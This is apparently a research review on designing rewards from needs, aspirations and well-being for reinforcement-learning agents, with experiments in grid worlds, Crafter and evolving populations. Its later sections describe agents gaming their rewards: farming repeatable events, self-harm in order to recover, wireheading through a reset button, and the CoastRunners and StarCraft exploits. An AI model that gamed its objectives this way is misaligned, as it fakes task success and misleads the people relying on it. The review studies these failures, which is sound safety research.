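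This loss of happiness depends heavily on how happiness is defined. Daswani and Leike reject reward as a measure of happiness because a designer can add a constant to every reward without changing the problem. The fixed aspiration level is such a constant. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 acts exactly like an ordinary agent whose estimates start at 90, yet on Dubey and colleagues' measure the first is mostly unhappy, while the second is unhappy only when it meets poison. On Daswani and Leike's measure, the two have the same happiness, apart from a scale factor. Their happiness is mostly negative while they learn that the world is worse than they first estimated, and zero on average once they have finished learning.

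### Momentary and longer-term well-being

Yue Gao and Shimon Edelman added a running average to the reward instead of subtracting it. In the four experiments in *Happiness as an intrinsic motivator in reinforcement learning*, simulated agents had to explore and forage. Their reward combined momentary well-being, which Gao and Edelman call hedonic, with longer-term well-being, which they call eudaimonic. With the right balance between the two, these agents outperformed agents whose reward was a standard measure of fitness. Gao (2016), in *Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-being Based Reward for Intrinsic Motivated Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adds that the agents had limited perception and that the weights were chosen by optimisation. The advantage therefore applies to the best balance, and an arbitrary mixture might have none.

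*Between Pleasure and Contentment* (Gao and Edelman, 2016), a companion study, shows when considering longer-term well-being helps, although its agents evolved rather than learned. An agent's momentary well-being H rose when it found food and fell as it used energy. Its longer-term well-being E was an average of H over a memory window, with extra weight on rises and falls. Its motivation was cH + (1−c)E. The agent searched farther away when its motivation exceeded a weighted average of its past motivation, and nearby otherwise.

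Where food was scarce, agents with c = 0.2, which relied mostly on the longer-term average, came to dominate the population, and a longer memory helped. Where food was plentiful, memory length made no difference. Agents that gave more weight to rises than to falls did better in all four environments, but when Gao and Edelman added poison, agents with a more negative outlook tended to do better.

In this model, doing better than usual makes an agent explore, whereas Dubey and colleagues' agents explore because their present results are not good enough. Exploring after success can work, perhaps because a lucky forager has energy to spare for a long trip, but it does little for an agent that has found nothing and needs to leave.

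### Pain as a reference point

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) adds a pain signal to Dubey and colleagues' reward. At each step, the agent labels the original reward "noxious" if it is negative and "harmless" otherwise. A small statistical model with fixed settings uses these labels to estimate the probability that the agent is in pain. The method then subtracts this probability, multiplied by a weight w₄, from the agent's reward.

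In the "normal" condition, noxious observations are much more likely when the agent is in pain. A run of them raises the estimated probability of pain to about 0.75, and a run of harmless ones lowers it to about 0.05. In the "chronic" condition, pain tends to persist, and a noxious observation has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain. The observations therefore provide no information about pain, and the estimate stays at about 0.78 regardless of what the agent observes.

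Petrowski and Gašić trained Q-learners in 7 × 7 grids with food and no poison. The table shows how many of 5,000 steps the best agents spent at the food when it moved every 1,250 steps, averaged over 300 worlds.

| Reward before pain | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Task score and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Comparison only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
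| All three terms | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

The pain signal makes a large difference only to agents without an aspiration level, because it mostly acts as one. Chronic pain subtracts a constant, which Petrowski and Gašić compare to a fixed aspiration level. In the top row, normal pain also subtracts a nearly constant amount. The task score there is never negative, so the agents never make a noxious observation, and their estimate settles at about 0.05 within a few steps. They improved even so. When the food stayed in one place, normal and chronic pain helped agents with the task score and expectation terms about equally, raising their scores from 1,973 to 2,296 and 2,295 out of 2,500.

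The best chronic-pain agent in the second row had negative well-being for most of its life and reached zero only at the food. Petrowski and Gašić compare this to addiction, in which a drug brings relief from a bad state but no lasting pleasure. The pattern follows from the weights, which added 0.4 to the agent's reward for food, before the expectation term, and subtracted 0.39 for the constant pain. With a smaller constant, the best policy would have been the same, but the reward at the food would have been positive. Chronic pain was also risky, because agents with it got the worst scores across all the settings Petrowski and Gašić tried with the task score and expectation terms.

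### Aspirations for an agent with needs

Dubey and colleagues' agents, like Petrowski and Gašić's, were all learning to collect a task score. If the reward is instead the change in well-being, its average over a long life is close to zero, because well-being cannot rise forever. An agent with an aspiration level above zero will therefore fall short of it on average, however high its well-being is.

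In an endless task, permanent dissatisfaction of this kind changes what the agent explores but not which policy is best. If the agent can die, the dissatisfaction can also change which policy is best. When death sets its well-being to −20, the corridor agent gains about 15 points by staying alive. At γ = 0.9, an aspiration level of 2 subtracts 20 points over the rest of an endless life, so dying early becomes the better choice. Dubey and colleagues' agents had lifetimes of fixed length, so they never faced this choice.

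If the agent can die, it is safer to put the optimism into its starting estimates, which encourage exploration without changing the reward. In an endless task, a Q-learner with a table of estimates behaves the same with high starting estimates as with a fixed aspiration level. Where Dubey and colleagues' agents could stay at the food, the best fixed level for agents rewarded only by comparison was 0.9, just below the 1 point that food paid. The agent then got a small positive reward for staying and a large negative one as soon as the food moved. An aspiration level can do something that starting estimates cannot only if it changes, as it did when the payoffs drifted and the best strategy was to keep raising the level. But once the level is above what any option pays, the agent's reward is negative even when it makes the best choice.

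## Open-ended worlds where no task score fits

Dubey and colleagues could easily tell how well their agents were doing, because food was worth 1 point and nothing else in the grid had a positive value. It is much harder to define a score for a world with many activities and no final goal.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, describes problems with three ways of choosing rewards for a simulated animal. If the designer rewards only a distant goal, such as surviving offspring, the animal must eat, grow and find a mate before it receives any reward, and it is unlikely to do all that by chance. If the designer rewards the steps along the way, the designer is deciding how the animal should live, and those rewards may do harm once the world changes. Rewards inferred from the behaviour of real animals do not help in situations those animals never met.

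### A survival game with 22 achievements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game for testing agents. Every episode takes place in a new two-dimensional world of 64 × 64 cells, with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent's food, water and rest levels fall over time, and it restores them by eating cows or fruit, drinking from lakes and sleeping where monsters cannot reach it. The agent loses health while any of these levels is at zero and when a zombie or skeleton attacks. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

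In each episode, the standard reward gives the agent 1 point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as drinking water, placing a table or collecting a diamond. It also adds 0.1 for every point of health the agent regains and subtracts 0.1 for every point the agent loses.

The health part of the reward is the change in well-being, where well-being is a tenth of the agent's health. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final value minus the initial one. An agent that starts with the maximum of 9 health points and dies loses 0.9 in total, however often it was wounded and healed in between. That is less than the reward for a single achievement, even one as easy as planting a sapling, so rounding the return up to a whole number gives the number of achievements, as Hafner notes.

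The designer chose the achievements, and they match the agent's needs poorly. The first drink earns 1 point and later drinks earn nothing, although the agent has to keep drinking to stay alive. There is no achievement for building a shelter. A diamond, which no recipe in the game uses, earns as much as the first drink.

Some of these points are also very hard to earn. To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which it can make only from wood, coal and iron beside a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. For some of the achievements, the results table shows the percentage of episodes in which Hafner's agents unlocked each one during a million steps of training. The novelty agent received reward only for unfamiliar images. The task-score agent used DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a model of the world and trains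 on imagined experience. The human figures come from 100 games by five practised players.

| Achievement | Random actions | Novelty reward | Task score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Eat a cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 17.1 | 89 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
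| Collect a diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |

To compare agents, Hafner combines the 22 success rates into a "Crafter score", a form of geometric mean in which progress on rare achievements counts most. Raising one success rate from 0 to 1 per cent improves the score about as much as raising 13 others from 90 to 95 per cent. The reward doesn't weight achievements this way, so agents pursue the score only indirectly. DreamerV2 scored 10.0 per cent and the human experts scored 50.5 per cent.

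Agents with far more experience have since outscored people. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained agents in a faster version of the game for 10 billion steps, 10,000 times as many as Hafner allowed. These agents received the state of the game directly instead of images, and scored 97.3 per cent on average. Training one took about ten hours on a single graphics card, so the rarity of the points is no longer an obstacle for anyone who can simulate the world that quickly.

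A robot or an animal cannot practise for 10 billion steps. Even in the simulator, the standard reward did not produce the behaviour that Park and colleagues wanted, because their agents ended episodes early once they had no more achievements to unlock. Dying is never the better choice under the reward as Hafner describes it, since it takes health to its lowest value, but an agent with nothing left to unlock loses at most 0.9 by dying. An agent used to rewards of 1 point may not learn from such a small loss. Park and colleagues added a penalty of 10 for death. The agents then lived longer and scored higher, because they had time for slow achievements such as waiting for crops to ripen.

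For one group of agents, they also added 0.1 points for every item gained. They subtracted 0.1 for every item placed, so that an agent could not gain points by putting down a stone and mining it again.

### Replacing the list with needs

*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* trains an agent in Crafter without using the game's achievements. The agent's only aim is to keep its internal state close to the ideal. It learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters, and combined these skills in a single policy.

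Crafter suits this approach because its agents already have internal variables that run down. Suppose a designer gives food, water, rest and health a set point of 9 each, defines drive as the sum of the squared shortfalls, and rewards decreases in drive. This kind of reward did best in Yoshida and colleagues' motor-control experiments. Drinking then earns reward whenever the agent is thirsty. Building a wall earns no immediate reward, so the agent has to learn its value from the injuries and broken sleep it prevents.

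Such an agent would have no reason to learn some of the achievements. Only four of the 22 directly involve meeting a need: drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant and waking up after sleep. Others help indirectly. Wood leads to a pickaxe, a pickaxe to stone and stone to a shelter, while saplings grow into food. Killing a zombie removes a threat, and swords may make that easier. But the furnace, coal and iron lead only to iron tools, and an iron pickaxe is needed only to mine diamonds, which meet no need. An agent trained on needs alone might never mine one, which would lower its Crafter score even if it stayed in perfect health.

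The shelters are weaker evidence for homeostasis than they seem, because agents trained on the task score also build them. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it learned to hide in caves from zombies, and to dig its own caves and block the entrances with stones. It also built bridges and tunnels, and sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. Park and colleagues' agents built shelters on water before they slept and blocked arrows with stones.

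None of these agents received points for a shelter. They had to sleep, and zombies are more common at night, so any reward that an agent loses by dying gives it a reason to hide. In many earlier test worlds an agent can survive by doing nothing, but Hafner designed Crafter to prevent this. The homeostatic result shows that an agent can learn survival skills in Crafter without a list of achievements, though the list might have taught them too.

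### Searching for the reward function

A designer who trusts neither a list of achievements nor a choice of needs can have a computer search for a reward. In the framework of Singh and colleagues, the designer supplies a *fitness function* F, which assigns a number to a whole life, and a set of environments. For each candidate reward r, an agent starts from scratch in an environment drawn from the set and learns from r alone. Its life produces a history h. The best reward is the one with the highest expected fitness:

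r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where the maximum is over candidate rewards, and the average is over environments and everything that can happen in them.

The agent never receives F, and r* can differ from F. If fitness is the number of offspring, rewarding only births would give a young agent nothing to learn from. A reward for eating or exploring can raise fitness by helping an agent with limited learning ability learn within its limited lifetime. The best reward therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the world.

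In two computational experiments, Singh and colleagues found that the best rewards could produce both ordinary goal-seeking and behaviour that the agent seemed to pursue for its own sake. They conclude that no sharp line separates the two. Rewarded behaviours differ in how directly they contribute to fitness.

The search takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs at least one full life of learning. Testing 1,000 candidate rewards in Crafter with ten lives each, at a million steps per life, would take 10 billion steps, as many as Park and colleagues used to train one expert. The designer also has to define fitness. Survival time is easier to specify than 22 achievements, but an agent selected only for survival time has as little reason to collect diamonds as a homeostatic agent does.

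### Rewards that change between generations

Bailey tries to avoid an explicit fitness function, since a permanent definition of success may not suit a changing world. Instead, creatures with unsuitable rewards die or leave few offspring, and the others pass their rewards on.

The creatures, called Ents, live in a simulated three-dimensional world with plants that grow from light. They can eat, move, process fruit, exchange goods and reproduce, and everything they do uses energy. An Ent lives for at most about 200 simulated seconds. All Ents share one policy network, which keeps learning throughout an experiment. A population that dies out is not replaced.

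The reward at each step is a weighted sum of seven components. At the start, an Ent receives 0.3 for each unit of food eaten, 1 for each offspring and −1 for an early death. The other four components are changes in the Ent's stock of goods, including coins, which are useless but initially give a reward of 0.3 each when picked up.

Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), adjusts every weight except the one for pain, which covers injury and early death. Each Ent inherits its mother's weights, along with an expectation of how much reward each component should have brought by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, the algorithm compares the reward she has accumulated from each component with that expectation. If a component has brought more than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation for it, and if it has brought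 less, both are lower. The rewards therefore change only when offspring are born, although the Ents' behaviour changes continually as they learn.

For example, suppose a mother is expected to have earned 6 points from coins by her age, which is 20 coins at 0.3 points each. If she has picked up only 12, earning 3.6 points, her offspring inherits a lower weight for coins. This calculation doesn't detect whether coins are harmful, but harm affects the average weight by changing which Ents reproduce, which Bailey likens to a majority vote. If coins take up so much time that collectors starve or fail to mate, most mothers will be Ents that neglected coins, and the average weight will fall.

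One weakness is that the comparison uses points instead of coins. If the weight rises to 0.31, the same 20 coins bring 6.2 points, which exceeds the old expectation without any change in behaviour. A weight could keep rising by itself unless the expectation rises fast enough to keep up.

In the main experiment, the supply of coins rose over 10,000 seconds from 10 every ten seconds to 107 or 150. Bailey compared populations with different combinations of genetic evolution, learning and reward updating. With a fixed reward, further learning would mostly have made the Ents better at collecting coins, which was ruining them. With reward updating, they stopped collecting coins, even though their initial rewards had encouraged it.

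In other experiments, coins acted as "vitamins", which added energy and made reproduction more likely, or as "poisons", which did the opposite. The strongest poison took away 2 units of energy, twice what a newborn Ent starts with, and cut the chance of reproduction by 90 per cent. The populations came to collect more of what helped them, and they responded appropriately to items they had never encountered.

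A homeostatic reward could handle much of this without being updated. If the reward were the change in an Ent's energy, a coin would give no reward, a vitamin a positive one and a poison a negative one. An individual could learn the difference within its lifetime, because the reward depends on an object's effect on the agent rather than on the type of object.

But only effects on a need would count. If a coin made Ents infertile and left their energy unchanged, an energy reward would not reflect the harm. Bailey's method could detect it, because Ents that collected the coins would have fewer offspring. However, the method can only adjust weights that the designer has already provided. In the experiment with unfamiliar items, there was a weight for coins from the start, set very low at 0.001.

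### Whether a satisfied agent explores

In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) argue that rewarding novelty still gives an agent goals from outside, because researchers have decided in advance that novelty is good. They consider avoiding death more fundamental, and argue that an agent with that one aim will develop others, such as finding energy and escaping predators. They propose training a recurrent network with a homeostatic reward and hypothesize that exploration and an implicit model of the world will emerge, but they report no experiment.

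One objection is that an agent with all its needs met has no reason to explore, and the mathematics of the change reward supports this. In an endless task, the agent can gain only by raising the discounted average of its future well-being. In the homeostatic case, that average cannot exceed zero, so an agent whose habits give it an average of −0.5 can gain at most 0.5 from any discovery. The higher its average already is, the less it can gain by exploring, which still uses energy and may be dangerous.

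Discounting weakens the incentive further. At γ = 0.99, a famine that begins 500 steps from now has less than 1 per cent of the weight of one that begins immediately. A well-fed agent therefore has almost no reason to look for a second source of food before the first runs out.

Yoshida's later experiment partly answers the objection, because the agents with memory learned to search whenever the food moved. Their energy fell on every step, so they could never stay satisfied for long, and neither can agents in Crafter. But Yoshida's agents were searching for food they already needed, in three places they had known throughout training. We can't tell from this result whether an agent would look for a fourth place while it could still eat at the first.

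Animals do explore without such a need. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats preferred unfamiliar spaces to food, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also stays appealing without further pairing with food or drink, whereas a learned reward loses its appeal. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive to explore is innate and evolved.

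This evidence counts against the idea that each animal learns to explore because exploring has met its needs. It is a weaker objection to Horibe and Yoshida, because training over many simulated lives can serve the same role as evolution. Yoshida tested the agents with their networks fixed, so they began each test life already disposed to search, even though they had acquired that behavior through a homeostatic reward. The hungry rat that ignores available food is harder for Horibe and Yoshida to explain, since a homeostatic agent would do that only if it expected exploring to leave it better off overall.

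People playing Crafter also seem to do more than keep their characters alive. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* reports that their exploration correlates with three measures that researchers have proposed as motives: entropy (roughly, the variety of situations a player encounters), information gain, and empowerment (a player's ability to influence what happens next). The exploration of agents trained on such motives showed no consistent relationship with these measures. The correlations do not establish what motivated the human players.

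A finite list of achievements, like a set of needs, gives an agent little reason to do anything new once it is largely satisfied. Park and colleagues' expert agents unlocked nearly every achievement and kept living, averaging 7,887 steps per recorded episode. They did nothing in about half of all steps, though some of that time was sleep or sensible waiting in a shelter.

The usual remedy is to reward exploration as well. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues call novelty rewards and homeostatic rewards complementary, and suggest using novelty rewards to improve exploration in homeostatic agents. Metoyer instead made exploration a need that grows with every step, so the agent cannot satisfy it permanently. In both approaches, the designer decides that exploring is good, a decision Horibe and Yoshida hoped to leave to the agent.

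## How agents game the signal

A need that keeps growing gives an agent a reason to keep acting, but it also lets the agent get reward repeatedly by relieving that need. The agent may learn *farming*, which is repeating a cycle of events in the world because part of the cycle gives reward, such as dropping a key to pick it up again. It may also learn *wireheading*, which is acting directly on the reward signal or its inputs instead of meeting the need.

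### Losing well-being in order to regain it

Suppose a designer counts every gain in well-being in full but multiplies every loss by a weight λ. An agent that loses one unit and regains it on the next step receives −λ and then 1, which is worth γ after discounting. If λ is smaller than γ, the total, γ − λ, is positive, and an agent that maximises its return will harm itself in order to recover.

The table gives the value of this cycle at γ = 0.9. An agent that leaves its well-being alone gets 0.

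| Weight on losses (λ) | One loss and recovery | Cycle repeated forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | +4.7 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −5.8 |

Slow healing makes the cycle less attractive, because a gain that comes k steps after the loss is multiplied by γ^k. At γ = 0.9, an injury that takes ten steps to heal is worth inflicting only if λ is below 0.35.

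Without discounting, the return is

W(T) − W(0) + (1−λ)L,

where L is the total of all the losses along the way. With λ below 1, the agent earns a bonus of 1−λ for every unit that it loses and later regains. With λ above 1, it pays a surcharge on every loss. The surcharge rules out self-harm, but it also makes the agent turn down temporary losses that lead to something better. At λ = 2 and γ = 0.9, losing 3 units in order to gain 5 on the next step is worth −1.5. At λ = 1 it is worth +1.5.

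The curved drive functions don't create this loophole, even though they make losses weigh more than gains. An agent that undoes a loss moves back along the same stretch of the curve, so it regains exactly the reward it lost.

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the first part of a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player collects creatures and trains them to fight. To encourage healing, the researchers rewarded every gain in the creatures' health but did not penalize losses, which is the case λ = 0. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earned nearly 2.5 points, more than the 2 points for winning a trainer battle or completing a step in the story.

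Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Both creatures have moves that drain health from the opponent, so the battles were nearly endless and the agent kept receiving rewards as Bulbasaur recovered. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre and was rewarded again. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 23 times for skilled human players, and they never reached the city beyond the cave. Without the healing reward, agents reached the city in 26 per cent of episodes.

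However, agents with other starting creatures generally did worse without the reward, because they stopped using the healing centres, where the game puts a player who has lost a battle. The experiments did not test the obvious alternative, a reward that also penalizes lost health.

An agent can also earn reward repeatedly from someone else's recovery. In battles in the video game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some units' shields regrow, and the agents lost no reward when this happened. They let those shields recover and then damaged them again instead of defeating the enemy. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recounts this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar pattern in human institutions, where people create problems so that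 they can resolve them, and calls it a "state-transition exploit". One of its examples is a hospital that raises its discharge rate by sending patients home too early and soon has to readmit them.

### Seeking danger for the sake of safety

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, asks what could separate pain from pleasure in a simple learning agent. An agent rewarded for repairing its injuries would injure itself to make more repairs, and one rewarded for avoiding injury would seek out danger so that it could be rewarded for returning to safety. Tomasik, who credits the example to lecture notes by Lenhart Schubert, concludes that the agent must try to get as far away from injury as possible.

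An agent rewarded only for recovery could gain by entering danger in order to escape it. A change reward with λ = 1 also penalizes entering danger. Suppose that being near a wolf lowers an agent's well-being by 5. Approaching the wolf earns −5, and escaping on the next step earns +5, discounted to 4.5 at γ = 0.9, for a total of −0.5. An agent that starts next to the wolf earns 5 for leaving, but it cannot increase its total reward by going back.

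The protection works only if well-being falls when the agent enters danger, and by as much as it rises when the agent escapes. If a sensor missed the approach but detected the escape, the agent could again gain reward by entering danger and leaving it. Without discounting, the loss and gain cancel out, so an agent that always escapes has no reason to seek danger or to avoid it.

Many rewards do not measure changes in anything, so gains and losses need not cancel over a cycle. An agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there instead of finishing the race because circling earned more reward. On average, it scored 20 per cent more than human players, according to the account that Dharna and colleagues collect. If the reward is instead the undiscounted change in well-being, a cycle that returns every need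 to its old level earns a total reward of zero. Metoyer tested whether such a limit is enough to keep a trained agent on its task.

### Three needs and a reset button

The agents in these experiments had needs for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h runs from 0, fully met, to 1, and starts every episode at 0.5. It grows by a fixed amount g on each step. A view that the agent has not yet seen in the episode lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking something up, or changing the state of a door, lowers the matching need by 1, which brings it to 0 or very close. The drive is the sum of squares,

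D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the reward is its decrease. The starting drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the needs grow slowly, picking up the key for the first time pays about 0.25, and so does opening the door.

In some set-ups, Metoyer gave the agent a way to wirehead. One of its seven actions, "done", normally has no effect in these puzzles, but Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero. An agent that takes this action at the start of an episode collects the full reward of 0.75 without touching a key or a door.

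Wireheading gets its name from experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares them to later work by Ring and Orseau, who showed that theoretical reinforcement learning agents would choose to use a "delusion box" that raised the reward they observed.

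Those agents could gain by abandoning everything else, but Metoyer's cannot, because the change reward limits what a reset can earn. The return from the needs equals the starting drive minus a weighted sum of the later drives, by the same rearrangement that relates change rewards to levels. The drive is never negative, so this return cannot exceed 0.75. A reset sets the drive to zero, which is one of its ordinary values, so the limit still holds. Pressing again gives reward only for undoing the growth in needs since the last press, and the agent has already lost reward for that growth. The limit would not hold for an agent that could overwrite the reward itself instead of the needs used to calculate it.

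An episode in which the agent does not solve the puzzle earns no task score, so its total return is also at most 0.75. Solving the puzzle gives a higher return. In the 200 DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked, the shortest solution took a median of 17 steps. A 17-step solution has a task score of 0.98, or about 0.83 after discounting at γ = 0.99, before counting any relief of needs. A path that solved the puzzle with one or two resets along the way returned at least 1.46 on every layout, at every growth rate for which agents had the reset.

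The best plan under this reward therefore uses the button once or twice and still solves the puzzle. On a simplified grid, the button improved the best plan's return by only 0.012 at g = 1/160 and 0.048 at g = 1/40.

### What the agents learned

Metoyer used PPO to train agents on the sum of the task score and the change reward. Each set-up had 20 training runs of 2 million steps, and a run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes in the last tenth of training. KeyCorridor is a second puzzle, in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

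| Puzzle and need growth per step | Advantage normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

An action's *advantage* is PPO's estimate of how much better it turned out than the critic expected. Normalisation rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience to a standard spread, so a rare success stands out in a batch where little else happened.

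Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. With normalisation on, agents trained on the task score alone solved it in 11 of 20 runs. The needs helped at g = 1/160, but with the reset added, agents did worse than those with no needs.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset on one step in seven, or about 91 times in an episode of 640 steps. Its needs never grow far, so it already collects most of the 0.75 reward available from them and can learn little from the signal except when to press. The frequent rewards for resets also set the scale in each normalised batch, so the goal, which a random agent rarely reaches, counts for less.

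The reset also reduces the reward for steps towards the goal. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their drive averaged between 0.018 and 0.043. At a typical moment, the reward for picking up the key could be no more than about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for an agent without the reset. With normalisation off, neither agents with the reset nor agents trained on the task score alone ever solved DoorKey, and this small reward may be why the reset agents did no better. It cannot fully explain the reset agents' results, because the task score alone was enough in all 20 KeyCorridor runs, so something about the needs and their reset must have hindered learning there.

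### Putting a price on the button

A charge for each press restored the task. The table covers DoorKey with g = 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

On the simplified grid, the best plan no longer includes pressing the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. That grid leaves out the need for new views, so the true threshold may be higher.

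A rough calculation suggests why so much changed between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. After discounting, an agent that presses at random loses about 0.14 points per episode to the lower penalty and 1.4 to the higher one. It can gain at most 0.75 from its needs, so random pressing still yields a net gain at 0.01 but a clear net loss at 0.1. At the higher penalty, the agent therefore has to change its behaviour to stop losing points.

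With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still pressed it at least once per episode. They also learned more slowly than agents without a reset, and their success rate averaged 0.60 over all of training, compared with 0.90.

### Whether the agents learned to tamper

The agents' policies stayed close to random, so Metoyer warns against describing these results as PPO learning to wirehead. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and with seven actions it cannot exceed 1.95. The table gives medians from the end of training in DoorKey. Without the reset, the "done" action had no effect.

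| Need growth and normalisation | Entropy with reset | Entropy without reset | Steps on "done" with reset | Steps on "done" without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160, on | 1.88 | 0.07 | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/160, off | 1.94 | 1.14 | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/40, on | 1.84 | 0.29 | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/40, off | 1.93 | 0.60 | 18.9% | 1.9% |

A random policy would press the button on 14.3 per cent of its steps. With slowly growing needs, the agents pressed it less often than that, so it is hard to say they sought it out. All 80 runs met the criterion for habitual tampering, more than five presses per episode, but a random policy would have met it too.

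The reward had shaped the agents' behaviour to some extent, since they pressed the button more often when their needs grew faster. With normalisation on and g = 1/40, the median agent spent 71 per cent of its steps on the button after 200,000 steps of training, but later settled at 27 per cent. The agents also picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent.

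The button did not draw agents away from a task they had mastered. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, with a median first success after only 27,344 steps. In 77 of those runs the agent failed by the end, but only 7 of the 77 showed signs that it had partly learned the task before losing it. In the other 70, the agent reached the goal by chance and never learned to repeat it.

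The replayed agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from their needs, but their total return was less than half of what they could have received by solving the puzzle. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the limit on the reward removed any incentive to give up the task, as the mathematics implied, but it did not ensure that the algorithm would learn the task. Researchers have proposed bounded goals as a safety measure. This result shows a gap in the argument for them, because reasoning about incentives applies to the best policy, and PPO did not come close to finding it.

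### Farming at a loss

Agents without a reset could still farm by dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey with normalisation on, this was more common when the needs grew faster. None of 20 runs ended in farming at g = 1/160, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

When replayed, farming agents trained at g = 1/20 had an average return of −0.94, while every layout had a solving path with a return of at least 0.97. Farming produced low returns because each pick-up relieved one need while the other two stayed close to their maximum. It is still better than doing nothing, since an idle agent's needs all reach 1 within ten steps at this growth rate, giving a return of about −2.1. An agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal can therefore improve its return considerably by repeatedly picking up the key.

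A little repetition may be right. At g = 1/20, the best path that Metoyer found included one extra drop and pick-up on 199 of the 200 layouts. The mistake was repeating the drop and pick-up for the whole episode.

Farming also depended on the details of training. With normalisation off, no DoorKey agent farmed the change reward, even at g = 1/40. In KeyCorridor, agents farmed early in training but later stopped. At the fastest growth rate, the median run peaked at 28 key pick-ups per episode, but every run ended with the puzzle solved.

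By contrast, when agents received a fixed bonus for each event and no penalty for growing needs, all 20 farmed the bonus, even with normalisation off. They picked things up about 297 times per episode and collected 77 points. Like the boat in the lagoon, they earned more reward this way than by doing the task.

### Needs compared with a novelty bonus

The three needs made DoorKey easier to learn, but mostly because the designer chose to reward two steps of the solution, taking the key and opening the door. Metoyer showed this by keeping only the need for new views and comparing it with a novelty bonus that shrank each time a view recurred in an episode. Agents solved the task in 17 of 20 runs with the bonus, but with the need they solved it in 11 when the need grew slowly (g = 1/640) and in none when it grew faster (g = 1/160).

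Regrowth did not help agents with the full set of needs either, although growing needs might be expected to speed up learning by putting an agent under time pressure. Agents whose needs grew at a rate of 1/160 first solved the puzzle after a median of 311,832 steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs never grew back.

Agents can also exploit a reward for novelty, because nothing limits how much novelty a world can supply. Peter Whidden rewarded an early Pokémon Red agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent left the first room but then stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Whidden reports, in an account included by Dharna and colleagues, that a stricter test of what counted as new solved the problem.

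### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before every round of tests except the first, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One of these relied on an index of how tempting farming should be, calculated from the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward. The index measured the discounted drive that an agent saves by repeatedly dropping and regrabbing the key instead of relieving the need once. Based on the index, lowering γ to 0.95 should have cut farming to at most 2 runs in 10, but it stayed at 7 in 10.

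Another hypothesis was that agents start farming because they have not yet found the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have left at most 4 farmers in 20 runs. There were 10, compared with 9 among agents that started in the usual place.

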